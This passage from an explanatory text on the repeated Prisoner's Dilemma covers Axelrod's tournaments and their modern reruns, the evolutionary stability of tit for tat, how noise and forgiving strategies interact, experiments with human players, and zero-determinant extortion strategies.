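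Two of the other objections are stronger. One is that a program's rank depends partly on matches between other programs. Tit for tat won the first tournament because of two other programs, Graaskamp and Downing, and someone dealing with a single known partner has no reason to care how a strategy would do against those two. An average over many opponents is useful mainly to a player who must choose a strategy before knowing whom they will meet.

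The other objection is that Axelrod used only one set of payoffs. Rapoport and colleagues suspect that tit for tat would lose if a single successful defection were worth as much as a long stretch of cooperation. They did not test this, but they cite 2011 simulations by Tobias Kretz in which different payoffs produced different winners.

### Running the old programs again

The code for the first tournament is lost. The Fortran code for the second tournament's entries survives on a University of Michigan web page last updated in 1996, but the program that ran the tournament does not. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the entries working on modern computers with as few changes as possible, then ran the whole tournament 25,000 times using Axelrod's five match lengths. Repetition matters because some of the entries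 make random choices, and Axelrod's published result came from a single run.

Tit for tat won about 63 per cent of the reruns. A program by Otto Borufsen of Norway, which had come third in 1980, won about 31 per cent, and seven others shared the rest. Roger Hotz's program came last, as it had in the original. Of the 63 programs, 40 changed places, but most moved by only one to three positions. Tit for tat was therefore the most likely winner, though Borufsen's program could easily have won with different random numbers.

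The biggest surprise was that Champion's program, the original runner-up, fell to 12th. It cooperated for ten moves and played tit for tat for the next fifteen. After that it defected only if its opponent had just defected, had cooperated less than 60 per cent of the time, and failed a random draw. The program counted the opponent's cooperative moves to apply this rule, but Knight and colleagues found that the code never reset the counter to zero. A count from one match could carry into the next and make a new opponent look more cooperative than it was.

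They corrected the error before running their tournaments. Nobody knows whether it affected the 1980 result, because the error would have done no harm if Axelrod ran each match separately. Champion may also have benefited from luck, a change to the code that has since been lost, or the way an older computer interpreted the code. The corrected program still averaged 2.79 points a move, close to tit for tat's 2.88, but it finished ahead of the programs now in second and third place in only one of the 25,000 runs.

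In the reruns, programs cooperated on 75 per cent of moves on average, and the leading ones cooperated almost perfectly with each other. Knight and colleagues attribute this to the entrants having read about the first tournament, which tit for tat won, and many having then written programs that resembled it or cooperated readily with it. These programs helped tit for tat win the second tournament as well.

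To test how secure that victory was, they added every combination of up to four newcomers, drawn from 209 strategies in a modern library. Tit for tat won between 61 and 85 per cent of these tournaments, depending on the number of newcomers. It came fourth when they added the strategies from a 2012 tournament built around zero-determinant strategies, which can force a fixed relation between the two players' scores.

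Tit for tat did much worse once players made mistakes. When Knight and colleagues gave every move a 1 per cent chance of being flipped, average cooperation fell from 75 to 65 per cent and the rankings changed completely. Borufsen's program came tenth, and tit for tat finished below it. A single mistake can set two tit-for-tat players retaliating against each other indefinitely, much as Joss's surprise defections did. The comparison is a little unfair to the entrants, because many would have written more forgiving programs if they had known about the errors.

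Axelrod had run a similar test and reached the opposite conclusion. In a note to his book, he reports rerunning the first tournament with a 1 per cent chance that a player would misread the other's last move. Tit for tat won, and he called it relatively robust to such errors. He used a different set of strategies and a different kind of mistake, so both results can be right, but the newer one shows that his conclusion does not hold in general.

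Finally, Knight and colleagues put all the original entries into a field of 272 strategies. The best original entry was again Borufsen's, which came 16th with 2.74 points a move. Eleven of the fifteen strategies above it were produced by computers, which tried out many variants and kept and adjusted those that scored well. One of these eleven won, with an average of 2.80. The original entries ranked higher when errors were added to this larger field. The best of them came fifth with an error rate of 1 per cent and third with 5 per cent. Some of the elaborate programs of 1980 had precautions that were wasted against friendly opponents in a tournament without errors.

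### Axelrod's four pieces of advice

Axelrod condensed his findings into four rules for playing the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma: don't be envious, don't be the first to defect, reciprocate both cooperation and defection, and don't be too clever. Some of these rules have held up better than others.

The advice not to defect first has the best support. Nice programs took the top eight places in the first tournament and nearly all of the top fifteen in the second. They also won 99.7 per cent of the regrouped tournaments, counting programs that defected only at the very end as nice. The top strategies in the field of 272 also cooperated strongly with one another. Axelrod limited this rule to relationships likely to last, because a player who will never see the other again has nothing to lose by defecting.

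Axelrod used "envy" to mean judging one's own score by the other player's. When he had his students play for imaginary dollars, he told them that only their own total mattered. They compared scores anyway, and eventually one of them defected to get ahead and the game deteriorated. Tournament results support his view that envy is a mistake. In a 2004 contest between 223 programs, those that won more matches tended to score fewer points, with a correlation of −0.45 between the two rankings. But the trained strategies in the enlarged field seem to have gained by exploiting weak opponents, which tit for tat never tries to do for long. Knight and colleagues think these winners fit a different set of rules better, one of which is to be "a little envious". Trying to beat every partner is still a mistake, but a player who meets many weak opponents loses points by not exploiting them.

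Reciprocity holds up as a principle, but the exact rule of one defection for each defection does not. Tit for two tats would have won the first tournament but came 24th in the second. Axelrod concluded that the right amount of forgiveness depends on whether endless feuds or exploitation is the greater danger. He thought something close to one-for-one was a good general choice, but in his closing chapter he recommended responding to a provocation with slightly less than one received, so that quarrels die out.

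Axelrod's warning against cleverness has held up worst. He had two reasons for it. Programs that tried to predict their opponents often failed to account for how those opponents reacted to them, and a very complicated program could look random, which gave others no reason to cooperate. Tit for tat was simple enough that an opponent could quickly see that cooperation was the best reply. Both dangers are real, and in 1980 longer programs did no better on average than short ones. But Borufsen's program, one of the longest entries with 77 statements to tit for tat's five, nearly matched tit for tat in the original field and beat it in the noisy and the enlarged ones. It played much like tit for tat, with extra steps for breaking out of mutual or alternating defection. Every 25 moves it checked whether its opponent seemed random or hostile, and if so it stopped cooperating.

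Marc Harper and colleagues trained their strategies in 2017 against more than 170 known strategies, many of which were also in the field of 272. Axelrod's entrants in 1980 didn't have this advantage. They had to guess what they would face, and most of those who tried to be clever guessed wrong.

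## When can reciprocity take hold among selfish players?

Axelrod's tournaments tested tit for tat only against the programs people entered. He and Hamilton wanted to know whether it could hold out against every possible strategy, and how it could have become common. Their 1981 paper divided the problem into three parts. Robustness means doing well among many different strategies. Stability means that once everyone uses a strategy, no newcomer can do better with another. Initial viability means being able to get started where nearly everyone defects. Their evidence for robustness came from the tournaments, and they gave proofs for the other two parts.

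In their model, pairs of individuals play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly, with offspring as the payoffs. Players cannot commit themselves in the ways Schelling described or switch partners. They can know only what has happened between the two of them, not how a partner has treated others.

### Why a known last round matters

Suppose everyone plays tit for tat for exactly 200 rounds and earns 600 points a match. A mutant that plays the same way but defects in round 200 earns 602, because nobody can retaliate after the end. Mutants like this spread until everyone defects in round 200. A new mutant that also defects in round 199 then gains 2 points, since its partner was going to defect in round 200 anyway. The same reasoning applies to round 198 and every round before it, so eventually everyone defects from the start and earns 200.

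The argument assumes that players can tell which round is the last. García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, point out that it can fail if the strategies are too simple to count that far. *Game theory in biology*, a review of the field by Leimar and McNamara (2023), reports that cooperation can also evolve over a fixed number of rounds if players' strategies vary enough.

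Axelrod and Hamilton avoided the problem by assuming that after every round the pair has the same chance, w, of meeting again. The average match then lasts 1/(1 − w) rounds, or 10 rounds if w is 0.9. Every match ends eventually, but players never know when they are in the last round, so the unravelling cannot start. When the players are people, w can also allow for impatience, since people usually value a payoff next year less than the same payoff today.

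### When tit for tat can resist newcomers

A newcomer can invade a population of tit-for-tat players if it scores more against them than they score against one another. The second round takes place with probability w, the third with probability w², and so on. A player who gets 1 point in every round can therefore expect a total of 1 + w + w² + …, or 1/(1 − w). Two tit-for-tat players always cooperate with each other and get R points each per round, so each can expect R/(1 − w), which is 30 points if R is 3 and w is 0.9.

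Only two of the newcomer's infinitely many possible strategies need checking. The newcomer's partner plays tit for tat, which responds only to the newcomer's last move, so at any point the partner is about to either cooperate or defect. Because w never changes, the newcomer faces the same future each time it returns to one of these two positions, so a move that is best there once is always best there.

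If the newcomer does best to cooperate with a partner who is about to cooperate, it will cooperate for ever and score the same as everyone else. If it does best to defect, its partner will defect next. If the newcomer then defects again, it will go on defecting for ever. If it cooperates instead, it returns to the starting position and defects once more. So the only strategies that could beat tit for tat are constant defection and alternating between defection and cooperation.

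A constant defector gets T once and P from then on, for a total of T + wP/(1 − w). It can't invade if

R/(1 − w) ≥ T + wP/(1 − w).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − w and rearranging gives

w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

An alternator gets T, S, T, S and so on, which adds up to (T + wS)/(1 − w²). It can't invade if

R/(1 − w) ≥ (T + wS)/(1 − w²).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − w² gives R(1 + w) ≥ T + wS, and therefore

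w ≥ (T − R)/(R − S).

With the standard payoffs, these limits are 2/4 and 2/3. Tit for tat can resist every newcomer if w is at least 2/3, which means games last three rounds or more on average. The table shows what a newcomer can expect against tit for tat.

| Newcomer's strategy | w = 0.9 | w = 0.6 | w = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | 7.5 | 4.3 |
| Always defect | 14 | 6.5 | 5.4 |
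| Alternate, starting with defection | 26.3 | 7.8 | 5.5 |

(Axelrod gives 6.2 as the last figure in his book, but his own formula yields 5.5.)

At w = 0.6, alternating is slightly better than cooperating because tit for tat forgives so quickly. Friedman's program in the first tournament never cooperated again after a single defection. Alternators would gain nothing by going back to cooperation against it, so a population using this strategy needs a w of only 1/2 to resist invasion. Below 1/2, constant defectors can invade any population that cooperates on the first move.

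Axelrod's main human example is the trench warfare of the First World War. According to the sociologist Tony Ashworth, whose research he used, soldiers on the two sides practised "live and let live" in about a third of the British divisions' tours in the trenches. One British officer learned that the French troops he was relieving had fired two shots for every one they received but had never fired first. Axelrod attributes this restraint to the same battalions facing each other for long periods, which made w high. In a more mobile war they would soon have moved on. His account depends on his judgement that the soldiers were in a Prisoner's Dilemma. In the short run, he thought, shooting to kill was better whatever the other side did, because it weakened an enemy they might later have to fight.

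The theory also predicts that cooperation will fail when w drops. Axelrod quotes an account of manufacturers near bankruptcy whose best customers start to claim that the goods are defective and refuse to pay.

### Getting started among defectors

Constant defection is stable whatever the value of w, because cooperating with someone who always defects never raises a player's score. If w is 0.9, defectors earn an expected 10 points from one another. A lone tit-for-tat player among them earns only 9, because it gets 0 in the first round and 1 in each later round.

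But two tit-for-tat players who meet earn 30 each. Suppose that a small group of them has a share p of its interactions within the group and the rest with defectors. A member does better than the defectors if

30p + 9(1 − p) > 10,

which simplifies to 21p > 1. The group can therefore gain a foothold if more than 1/21 of its members' interactions, or about 5 per cent, are with one another. The defectors still average about 10, because the group is too small for them to meet its members often.

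If w is only 0.5, p must exceed 1/5. Even then, the group's success would not last, because tit for tat, once common, needs a w of at least 2/3 to resist players who alternate between defecting and cooperating.

The group's members must meet one another more often than they would by chance. Axelrod imagined a business school class whose graduates join different firms but still do some of their business with each other. A large enough group does not need these extra meetings. If everyone meets at random and w is 0.9, tit for tat does better than constant defection once it makes up more than 1/17 of the population.

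A group of defectors can't reverse the process, which led Axelrod and Hamilton to conclude that "the gear wheels of social evolution have a ratchet". No strategy can average more than 3 points a round against itself, and a population of tit-for-tat players already gets 3. If w is high enough for the population to resist a single newcomer, newcomers who arrive in a group can't average more than 3 either, whether they play the natives or one another.

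Cooperation could also have started among relatives. Suppose an animal gains half as much from a sibling's offspring as from its own, because they share many genes. If the sibling defects, then under the standard payoffs cooperating is worth 0 + 5/2 = 2.5 and defecting is worth 1 + 1/2 = 1.5. If the sibling cooperates, defecting is still slightly better, at 5 + 0/2 = 5 compared with 3 + 3/2 = 4.5. This turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into a game of Chicken. With closer relatives, cooperating could be better whatever the other animal does.

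Animals can't always tell who their relatives are, and Axelrod and Hamilton suggested that whether a partner returns help is a useful clue to kinship. Natural selection would then favour animals that stop helping partners who don't reciprocate. Once animals did this, cooperation could spread to unrelated partners. Robert Trivers had already argued in 1971 that reciprocity could sustain help between distantly related or unrelated individuals, as Hochberg recounts in *Complexity in the Evolution of Cooperation*.

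### Cleaner fish and gut bacteria

Reciprocity also requires a player to retaliate against the right partner. People can recognise many faces, but simpler organisms need another way to keep track of their partners. A hermit crab stays with the same sea anemone, and other animals meet their partners in a fixed place. Axelrod and Hamilton give the example of small cleaner fish, which eat parasites off larger fish, sometimes from inside their mouths. This cleaning happens on coasts and reefs, where the animals have settled territories, and seems to be unknown in the open sea.

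Axelrod and Hamilton also gave an example in which w falls. Bacteria that are harmless or even helpful in a healthy gut can contribute to a dangerous infection when the gut is perforated. They suggested that a microbe gains less by sparing a host that may soon die, and more by multiplying fast and moving on. But a perforated gut also lets bacteria into parts of the body where they do more harm, so this observation can't show that they are responding to the host's chances of survival.

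Biologists have since become more cautious about such examples. Leimar and McNamara accept that a large fish spares its cleaner because it may need cleaning again, but they do not count this as strict reciprocity, which requires each side to punish cheating by withholding help. Cleaners do cheat, however, because they prefer to bite off the client's mucus, and a client may respond by leaving or chasing the cleaner away.

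Leimar and McNamara complain that Axelrod and Hamilton offered no specific evidence for their biological applications. This is a little harsh, because the 1981 paper cites the finding that territorial birds react more aggressively to a recording of a stranger's song than to a neighbour's. But later research has found few clear cases of reciprocity among animals. One team concluded that sticklebacks play tit for tat when they approach a predator in pairs, but other researchers doubt that the fish are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Vampire bats share blood with hungry companions, perhaps partly out of reciprocity, but kinship and the choice of good partners may also explain the sharing. In one experiment, blue jays didn't learn to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but they did learn to when cooperating brought a larger reward whatever the partner did.

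Hammerstein's *Why Is Reciprocity So Rare in Social Animals?* reports that three decades of research had found only a modest number of examples of reciprocity in animals, and surprisingly little evidence even in primates. The proofs show that reciprocity can be stable under certain conditions, but apparently few animals meet them.

### Fair and unfair equilibria

Even where the conditions hold, they don't guarantee a good outcome. Aumann's 1959 result belongs to a family that game theorists call the folk theorem. In the version García and van Veelen use, if w is high enough, any pair of average payoffs the game allows can arise in equilibrium, as long as each player gets at least P. The players can follow almost any pattern if each expects a departure from it to lead to endless defection.

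Axelrod describes an equilibrium of this kind between a bully and a meek player. The bully alternates defection with cooperation, and never cooperates again if the meek player defects even once. The meek player cooperates in every round, and would stop only if the bully defected twice in a row. If w is 0.9, the bully gets 40.5 points and the meek player 14.2. The meek player is better off putting up with the bully, because it would get only 10 by defecting from the start, and 12.6 by waiting for the bully's first cooperative move and defecting then.

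Prejudice can sustain itself in the same way. Axelrod imagined a town with 80 Greens and 20 Blues, in which people play tit for tat with their own group and always defect against the other. Nobody gains by being the only one to behave differently. If w is 0.9 and everyone deals with everyone else, the Greens average 26 points per relationship and the Blues 13.8, because a larger share of the Blues' dealings are with the other group. Both groups would average 30 if they cooperated with everyone.

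### Why the ratchet can slip

Evolutionary biologists usually require more of a stable strategy than Axelrod did. When John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the evolutionarily stable strategy in 1973, they gave it two conditions. First, no newcomer may score more against the natives than the natives score against one another. Second, if a newcomer scores the same, the natives must score more against the newcomer than newcomers score against each other. Axelrod checked only the first in his proof. In his book he called strategies that meet it "collectively stable", and wrote in a note that the two definitions are equivalent for nice strategies.

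They are not equivalent, because a player who cooperates unconditionally scores the same as a tit-for-tat player when there are no defectors. Selten and Peter Hammerstein showed in 1984 that tit for tat therefore fails the second condition. Unconditional cooperators can become common by chance, because natural selection does not favor tit for tat over them.

This leaves the population open to defectors. If w is 0.9, a constant defector gets 50 points from an unconditional cooperator and 14 from a tit-for-tat player, while unconditional cooperators and tit-for-tat players get 30 from one another. Defectors can invade once unconditional cooperators exceed 4/9 of the population. As the defectors spread, they drive out the unconditional cooperators first, and tit for tat may then recover. But if tit-for-tat players make up less than 1/17 of the population by then, they can't recover unless they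 cluster.

Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, extended the criticism to every strategy that doesn't randomise. For example, tit for two tats does as well as tit for tat when everyone is nice, but it can spread if mutants keep appearing who defect on the first move and play tit for tat afterwards. Against such a mutant, a tit-for-tat player falls into alternating defections and expects 23.7 points if w is 0.9, while a player using tit for two tats overlooks the first defection and expects 27.

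In general, a population may never face a situation that would reveal how its members respond. Newcomers who would respond differently can then enter unnoticed, and the difference may matter when some third strategy appears. Mistakes reduce this problem because sooner or later they produce every situation. *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* shows that if players always have some chance of making a mistake, a pure strategy can be evolutionarily stable, provided it is the best reply to itself after every possible history. This condition resembles Selten's test for credible threats.

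Mistakes also complicate Axelrod and Hamilton's claim that it makes little difference whether players move at the same time or take turns. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* finds that the claim holds without mistakes, at least for strategies that depend only on the previous round. With mistakes, no cooperative strategy of this type is evolutionarily stable when players take turns.

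In *In and out of equilibrium I*, García and van Veelen (2016) report many strategies that are stable in a weaker sense. No newcomer can beat these "neutrally stable" strategies, but some can equal them. Tit for tat is neutrally stable when w is above 2/3. García and van Veelen (2018) explain that a population can leave any equilibrium if a harmless mutant spreads by chance and opens the way for another mutant.

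Defection is vulnerable to this too. Among constant defectors, a mutant that defects first and then copies its partner behaves like everyone else. Once these mutants exceed about a quarter of the population, a strategy that cooperates in the first two rounds and then copies its partner can invade, given the payoffs García and van Veelen used and w = 0.75. It earns one point less in the first round than it would by defecting, but the mutants respond by cooperating from the second round on.

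García and van Veelen ran simulations with populations of 512 and 1,024, starting from constant defection and setting no limit on how complicated strategies could become. Cooperation rose, collapsed and rose again. Axelrod had seen such cycles in his later simulations, although he used only 20 individuals and at most 150 generations. García and van Veelen conclude that more sophisticated strategies can't prevent the cycles, and that the level of cooperation depends more on which mutants tend to appear.

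Axelrod and Hamilton's ratchet therefore doesn't hold permanently. Their calculation still explains why a population of tit-for-tat players can resist direct invasion by defectors. Cooperation may last a long time, but it isn't guaranteed to.

### What a reformer can change

Axelrod ends his analysis with practical advice on how to encourage cooperation. Most of it follows from the two limits on w, since one can either raise w or change the payoffs so that a lower w is enough.

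Partners can raise w by staying in a relationship longer or by meeting more often. If people value a payoff two years away half as much as one today, meeting every two years gives a w of 0.5, which is below the minimum of 2/3 for tit for tat. Meeting every year raises w to about 0.71, just above that minimum. Organisations have a similar effect when they group people who work on related tasks, because those people then deal repeatedly with the same few colleagues.

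Negotiators can also divide a large exchange into stages. After the 1973 war, Henry Kissinger arranged for Israel to withdraw from the Sinai in steps, which he coordinated with Egyptian moves towards normal relations, so neither side had much to gain by cheating at any one stage. The same is true of the two donors to the Red Cross in Schelling's example.

Changing the payoffs can help reciprocity take hold even if defection remains tempting. If a government fines players half a point for each defection, T falls to 4.5 and P to 0.5. The game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma, but the w required for tit for tat drops from 2/3 to 1/2. Teaching people to care about each other has a similar effect. If each player values a partner's points at a fifth of their own, a w of about 0.54 is enough. Axelrod warns that selfish people can take advantage of those who care, so he advises being generous at first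 and continuing only with people who respond in kind.

Axelrod also recommends teaching reciprocity, even to people one will never meet, because people who reciprocate help make exploitation unprofitable. He argues that unconditional cooperation spoils the other player and leaves the rest of the community to deal with the result. This argument is stronger than he knew, because unconditional cooperators also allow defectors to invade a population of tit-for-tat players.

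Finally, a reformer can make it easier for people to recognise their partners and find out what those partners did. A high w does little to sustain cooperation if cheating goes unnoticed. For years, governments could not agree to ban all nuclear tests, partly because their instruments could not reliably distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake.

Sometimes a reformer wants to prevent cooperation. Firms that keep their prices high together are cooperating at their customers' expense, and Axelrod points out that they have good reason to keep new competitors out. A government that wants to break up this arrangement can make it easier for new firms to enter.

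## What do errors and extortion do to tit for tat?

Poor instruments can hide cheating or report cheating that never happened. A player who means to cooperate may also defect by accident. Game theorists call both kinds of error noise. Tit for tat copes badly with either, because it responds to the observed move regardless of what the other player intended.

Suppose that two players are using tit for tat and Row defects by mistake in round 3.

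| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row | C | C | D (mistake) | C | D | C | D |
| Column | C | C | C | D | C | D | C |

Column punishes Row's mistake by defecting in round 4, Row punishes that defection in round 5, and so on. The players take turns getting 5 and 0, so each averages 2.5 per round instead of the 3 they would get if both cooperated.

Only another mistake can end the feud. If the player whose turn it is to defect cooperates by accident, both players go back to cooperating. If the other player defects by accident, both keep defecting until a further mistake restarts the feud. If both players make mistakes equally often, these changes balance out, and all four outcomes are equally common in the long run. Each player then averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4, or 2.25, the same as if both chose their moves by tossing a coin.

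Making mistakes rarer doesn't raise this long-run average, because the mistakes that restore cooperation become rarer by the same proportion as those that break it. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that tit for tat's performance deteriorates drastically even at arbitrarily low noise levels. If each player makes a mistake on 1 per cent of moves, the first mistake comes after about 50 rounds on average, so a short match may end before one occurs.

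Axelrod called tit for tat relatively robust to misread moves, but later reconsidered. In *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Wu and Axelrod (1995) treat noise as a common problem in real interactions and compare three ways of coping with it.

### Generosity, contrition and win-stay lose-shift

Generous tit for tat forgives some defections at random. Contrite tit for tat keeps track of who is in the wrong, so a player who has defected by mistake accepts one punishment without retaliating. Win-stay lose-shift, also called Pavlov, repeats its last move if that move earned 5 or 3 and switches if it earned 1 or 0, regardless of who is to blame.

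The table shows what happens after Row's mistake in round 3, with Row's move listed first. The last column gives the pair's total loss compared with steady cooperation.

| Both players use | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Points lost by the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | D, C | C, D | D, C | 1 a round until the next mistake |
| Generous tit for tat, forgiving 1 in 3 | D, C | C, D (2 times in 3) | D, C (4 times in 9) | 3 on average |
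| Contrite tit for tat | D, C | C, D | C, C | 2 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | D, C | D, D | C, C | 5 |

Contrition repairs the error with the smallest loss here, and the players split that loss evenly. Under win-stay lose-shift, Column bears the whole loss. Row gets 5 and then 1, the same total as two rounds of cooperation, while Column gets 0 and then 1.

But contrition works only if the offender knows about the offence. If Column mistakenly thinks that Row defected, Column retaliates and believes it is justified. Row sees an unprovoked attack and retaliates too, and the feud begins as before. Generosity helps with both kinds of error, because a generous player doesn't need to know who was at fault.

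Too much generosity invites exploitation. Suppose that a player forgives each defection with probability q, and that the match is long enough for the first few rounds not to matter. A partner who always defects gets 5 with probability q and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 + 4q. This is no better than steady cooperation if q is at most 1/2. A partner who alternates between defecting and cooperating is harder to deter. The defection earns 5, because it follows a cooperative move. The next move, cooperation, earns 3 if the generous player forgives and 0 if not, or 3q on average. Alternating therefore doesn't pay if

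(5 + 3q)/2 ≤ 3,

which gives q ≤ 1/3. For other payoffs, the limit is the smaller of (R − P)/(T − P) and 1 − (T − R)/(R − S).

The safe rate of forgiveness is lower if the match may end soon. With continuation probability w, deterring the alternator requires q ≤ 1 − 2/(3w), which is 0.26 when w is 0.9. At w = 2/3 the limit is zero, so any forgiveness would fail to deter the alternator. The payoffs matter too. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) uses a game in which a player who cooperates gives up c so that the partner gains b. The generous strategy in that game forgives with probability 1 − c/b, or three times in four if b is four times c.

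### Which repair works best?

Which version of tit for tat copes best with errors depends on the other players. Wu and Axelrod found generous tit for tat highly effective among players who had not adapted to errors. If the others had adapted, contrite tit for tat was even better, because it restored cooperation quickly without letting anyone exploit it. They concluded that win-stay lose-shift was not robust.

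Win-stay lose-shift has done better in evolutionary simulations. Grim (1996), in *Spatialization and greater generosity in the stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma*, recounts that when players made random errors in a 1992 simulation by Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund, a more generous version of tit for tat took over from the original. In 1993, Nowak and Sigmund reported that win-stay lose-shift did better still when players could also base their choices on their own last move. In the later simulations by Hilbe and colleagues, strategies resembling win-stay lose-shift came to dominate as populations grew.

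Win-stay lose-shift has one clear advantage over tit for tat in an evolving population. If it defects by accident against an unconditional cooperator, it earns 5, so it keeps defecting. This stops unconditional cooperators from spreading, as they can among tit-for-tat players, and making it easier for defectors to invade.

Win-stay lose-shift has the weakness that it cooperates with a constant defector every second round. The defector gets 5 and 1 in turn, an average of 3, while win-stay lose-shift gets 0 and 1. With the standard payoffs, the defector therefore does as well as each of two mutual cooperators, and slightly better if the match may end, because the 5 comes first. If T + P were less than 2R, win-stay lose-shift could resist invasion by constant defectors in a sufficiently long match. In the game with costs and benefits, this requires a benefit of more than twice the cost. Some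 of the disagreement therefore comes from the choice of payoffs. Some also comes from the choice of opponents, since this weakness hurts the strategy in a tournament with many hostile entries but not in a population that has already become cooperative.

Win-stay lose-shift can be beaten even where the payoffs suit it. *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2013) sets the benefit of cooperation at three times the cost and identifies a strategy that natural selection favours over win-stay lose-shift. The paper's simulated populations still spent much more time near win-stay lose-shift than chance would predict.

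### What people do when moves go wrong

In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had 384 people at Harvard play repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas for money. After each round, a pair had a 7/8 chance of continuing. In the noisy games, the computer sometimes reversed a player's choice. The partner saw only the resulting move and couldn't tell whether it was deliberate.

The researchers then estimated which of 20 strategies best explained the choices in each person's last four matches. The percentages below are for games in which a player who cooperated lost 2 points and the partner gained 8.

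| | No errors | 1 move in 16 reversed | 1 move in 8 reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall cooperation | 78 | 82 | 59 |
| Cooperated again after a partner's first defection | 42 | 77 | 66 |
| Returned to cooperation after retaliating | 19 | 47 | 32 |
| Used tit for tat | 14 | 4 | 7 |
| Used tit for two tats or tit for three tats | 0 | 66 | 29 |
| Always defected | 7 | 5 | 23 |

Noise made people more patient. Many wrote afterwards that they had let a first defection pass because they took it for an error. Most of the patient players seem to have waited for a second or third defection before responding, whereas generous tit for tat forgives at random. Their strategies required remembering more than the last round, which many evolutionary models don't allow.

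Nobody appeared to use win-stay lose-shift, although the payoffs in the table were chosen to make it an equilibrium. Fudenberg and colleagues had suspected that people would find it strange to cooperate just after both players had defected, as the strategy requires. Tit for two tats was popular but was not an equilibrium in any version of the game, because a player can exploit it as Tester did in Axelrod's second tournament. Few people at Harvard seem to have tried to exploit it this way.

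People also cooperated more when the benefit of cooperation was larger. When the computer reversed one move in eight and the benefit was 1.5 times the cost, constant defection was the only equilibrium, and people cooperated 32 per cent of the time. At higher benefits they cooperated 49 to 61 per cent of the time. Constant defection remained common in those games even though it earned poor scores. The researchers took this as a sign that people had not finished learning. In earlier experiments without noise, by Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette, constant defection and tit for tat accounted for most of the play.

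In *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar controlled how the partner behaved, whereas the games above were between people. Noise reduced people's cooperation with a partner who played strict tit for tat, but a slightly more generous partner overcame the effect.

### Forcing an unfair share

Tit for tat links the two players' scores so that neither can get far ahead of the other. For three decades, hardly anyone suspected that a player could link them unequally. The computational scientist William Press and the physicist Freeman Dyson described a family of strategies that do this in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (2012). They called them zero-determinant strategies because the proof works by making a determinant equal zero. A player who uses one forces a linear relation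 between the two long-run scores, whatever the opponent does.

A player's surplus is the amount by which their average score exceeds the 1 point for mutual defection. To get three times Column's surplus, Row needs to remember only the last round and cooperate with the probability in the second column of this table.

| Last round (Row, Column) | Row's chance of cooperating next | Change from Row's last move | Row's surplus minus 3 × Column's |
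|---|---|---|---|
| C, C | 11/13 | −4/26 | 2 − 6 = −4 |
| C, D | 1/2 | −13/26 | −1 − 12 = −13 |
| D, C | 7/26 | +7/26 | 4 + 3 = +7 |
| D, D | 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

The third column counts Row's last move as 1 if it was cooperation and 0 if it was defection. If Row has just cooperated and will do so again with probability 11/13, for example, the change is 11/13 − 1 = −2/13, or −4/26. In every line, the change is 1/26 of the number in the last column. Over a long match the changes must average zero, because Row's rate of cooperation can't keep rising or falling forever. The numbers in the last column must therefore average zero too, which means that Row's surplus is three times Column's. This holds however Column plays, even if Column remembers more of the match than Row does.

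Column still controls the size of the surpluses. If Column always cooperates, Row cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11, because at that rate the switches to defection (7 × 4/26) balance the switches back (4 × 7/26). Row then averages (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11 = 41/11, or about 3.73, and Column averages 21/11, or about 1.91. If Column always defects, Row soon does too, and each gets 1. If Column cares only about its own points, it should therefore cooperate in every round, even though Row gets the larger share.

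Tit for tat is the fair member of the same family, the one that makes the two players' surpluses equal. When it meets this extortioner, its rule requires equal surpluses, while the extortioner's rule requires Row's to be three times as large. Both rules can hold only if both surpluses are zero, so the match ends in mutual defection at 1 point each. Tit for tat keeps the extortioner from getting ahead, but it gives up the 1.91 points it could have had by always cooperating.

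Other strategies in the family fix the opponent's score. Row can fix Column's score at 2 points a round by cooperating with probability 3/4 after both cooperate, 1/4 after only Row cooperates, 1/2 after only Column cooperates and 1/4 after both defect. Row can choose any score for Column from 1 to 3, but can't fix its own score in this way.

As the extortion factor rises, Row's best possible score approaches 13/3, but Column's approaches 1, which leaves Column almost no reason to cooperate. Press and Dyson distinguished between two kinds of opponent. The first simply adjusts its play to raise its own score, and in all their numerical trials it ended up giving the extortioner the maximum. The second realises that Row might change strategy and can hold out for a better deal, though this lowers both players' scores. Row's best reply is to make herself unable to respond, and Press and Dyson imagined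 her going to lunch and leaving the strategy running. This gives her the same advantage as Schelling's bargainer who can't receive letters.

### Extortioners in a population

If extortioners do well and multiply, they meet one another more often. Two extortioners with a factor of 3 must each get three times the other's surplus, so both get none. Hilbe and colleagues found that extortion does not last in large populations for this reason, though it can help cooperation get started. Extortioners earn as much as constant defectors when the two meet, so they can spread by chance among defectors. Once extortioners are common, strategies that cooperate with one another can invade.

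Extortioners fare better in very small populations (about ten or fewer in these simulations), because outscoring one's neighbours matters more there than scoring well. They can also succeed when the two players belong to separate populations, such as hosts and the microbes living inside them, because extortioners then never meet one another. The population that evolves more slowly benefits. In one simulation, slowly evolving hosts got over 90 per cent of the surplus on average.

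Adami and Hintze (2012), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, also found that coercive strategies evolve into less coercive ones. They noted an exception for players who can recognise others using the same strategy, and so can exploit only those using a different one.

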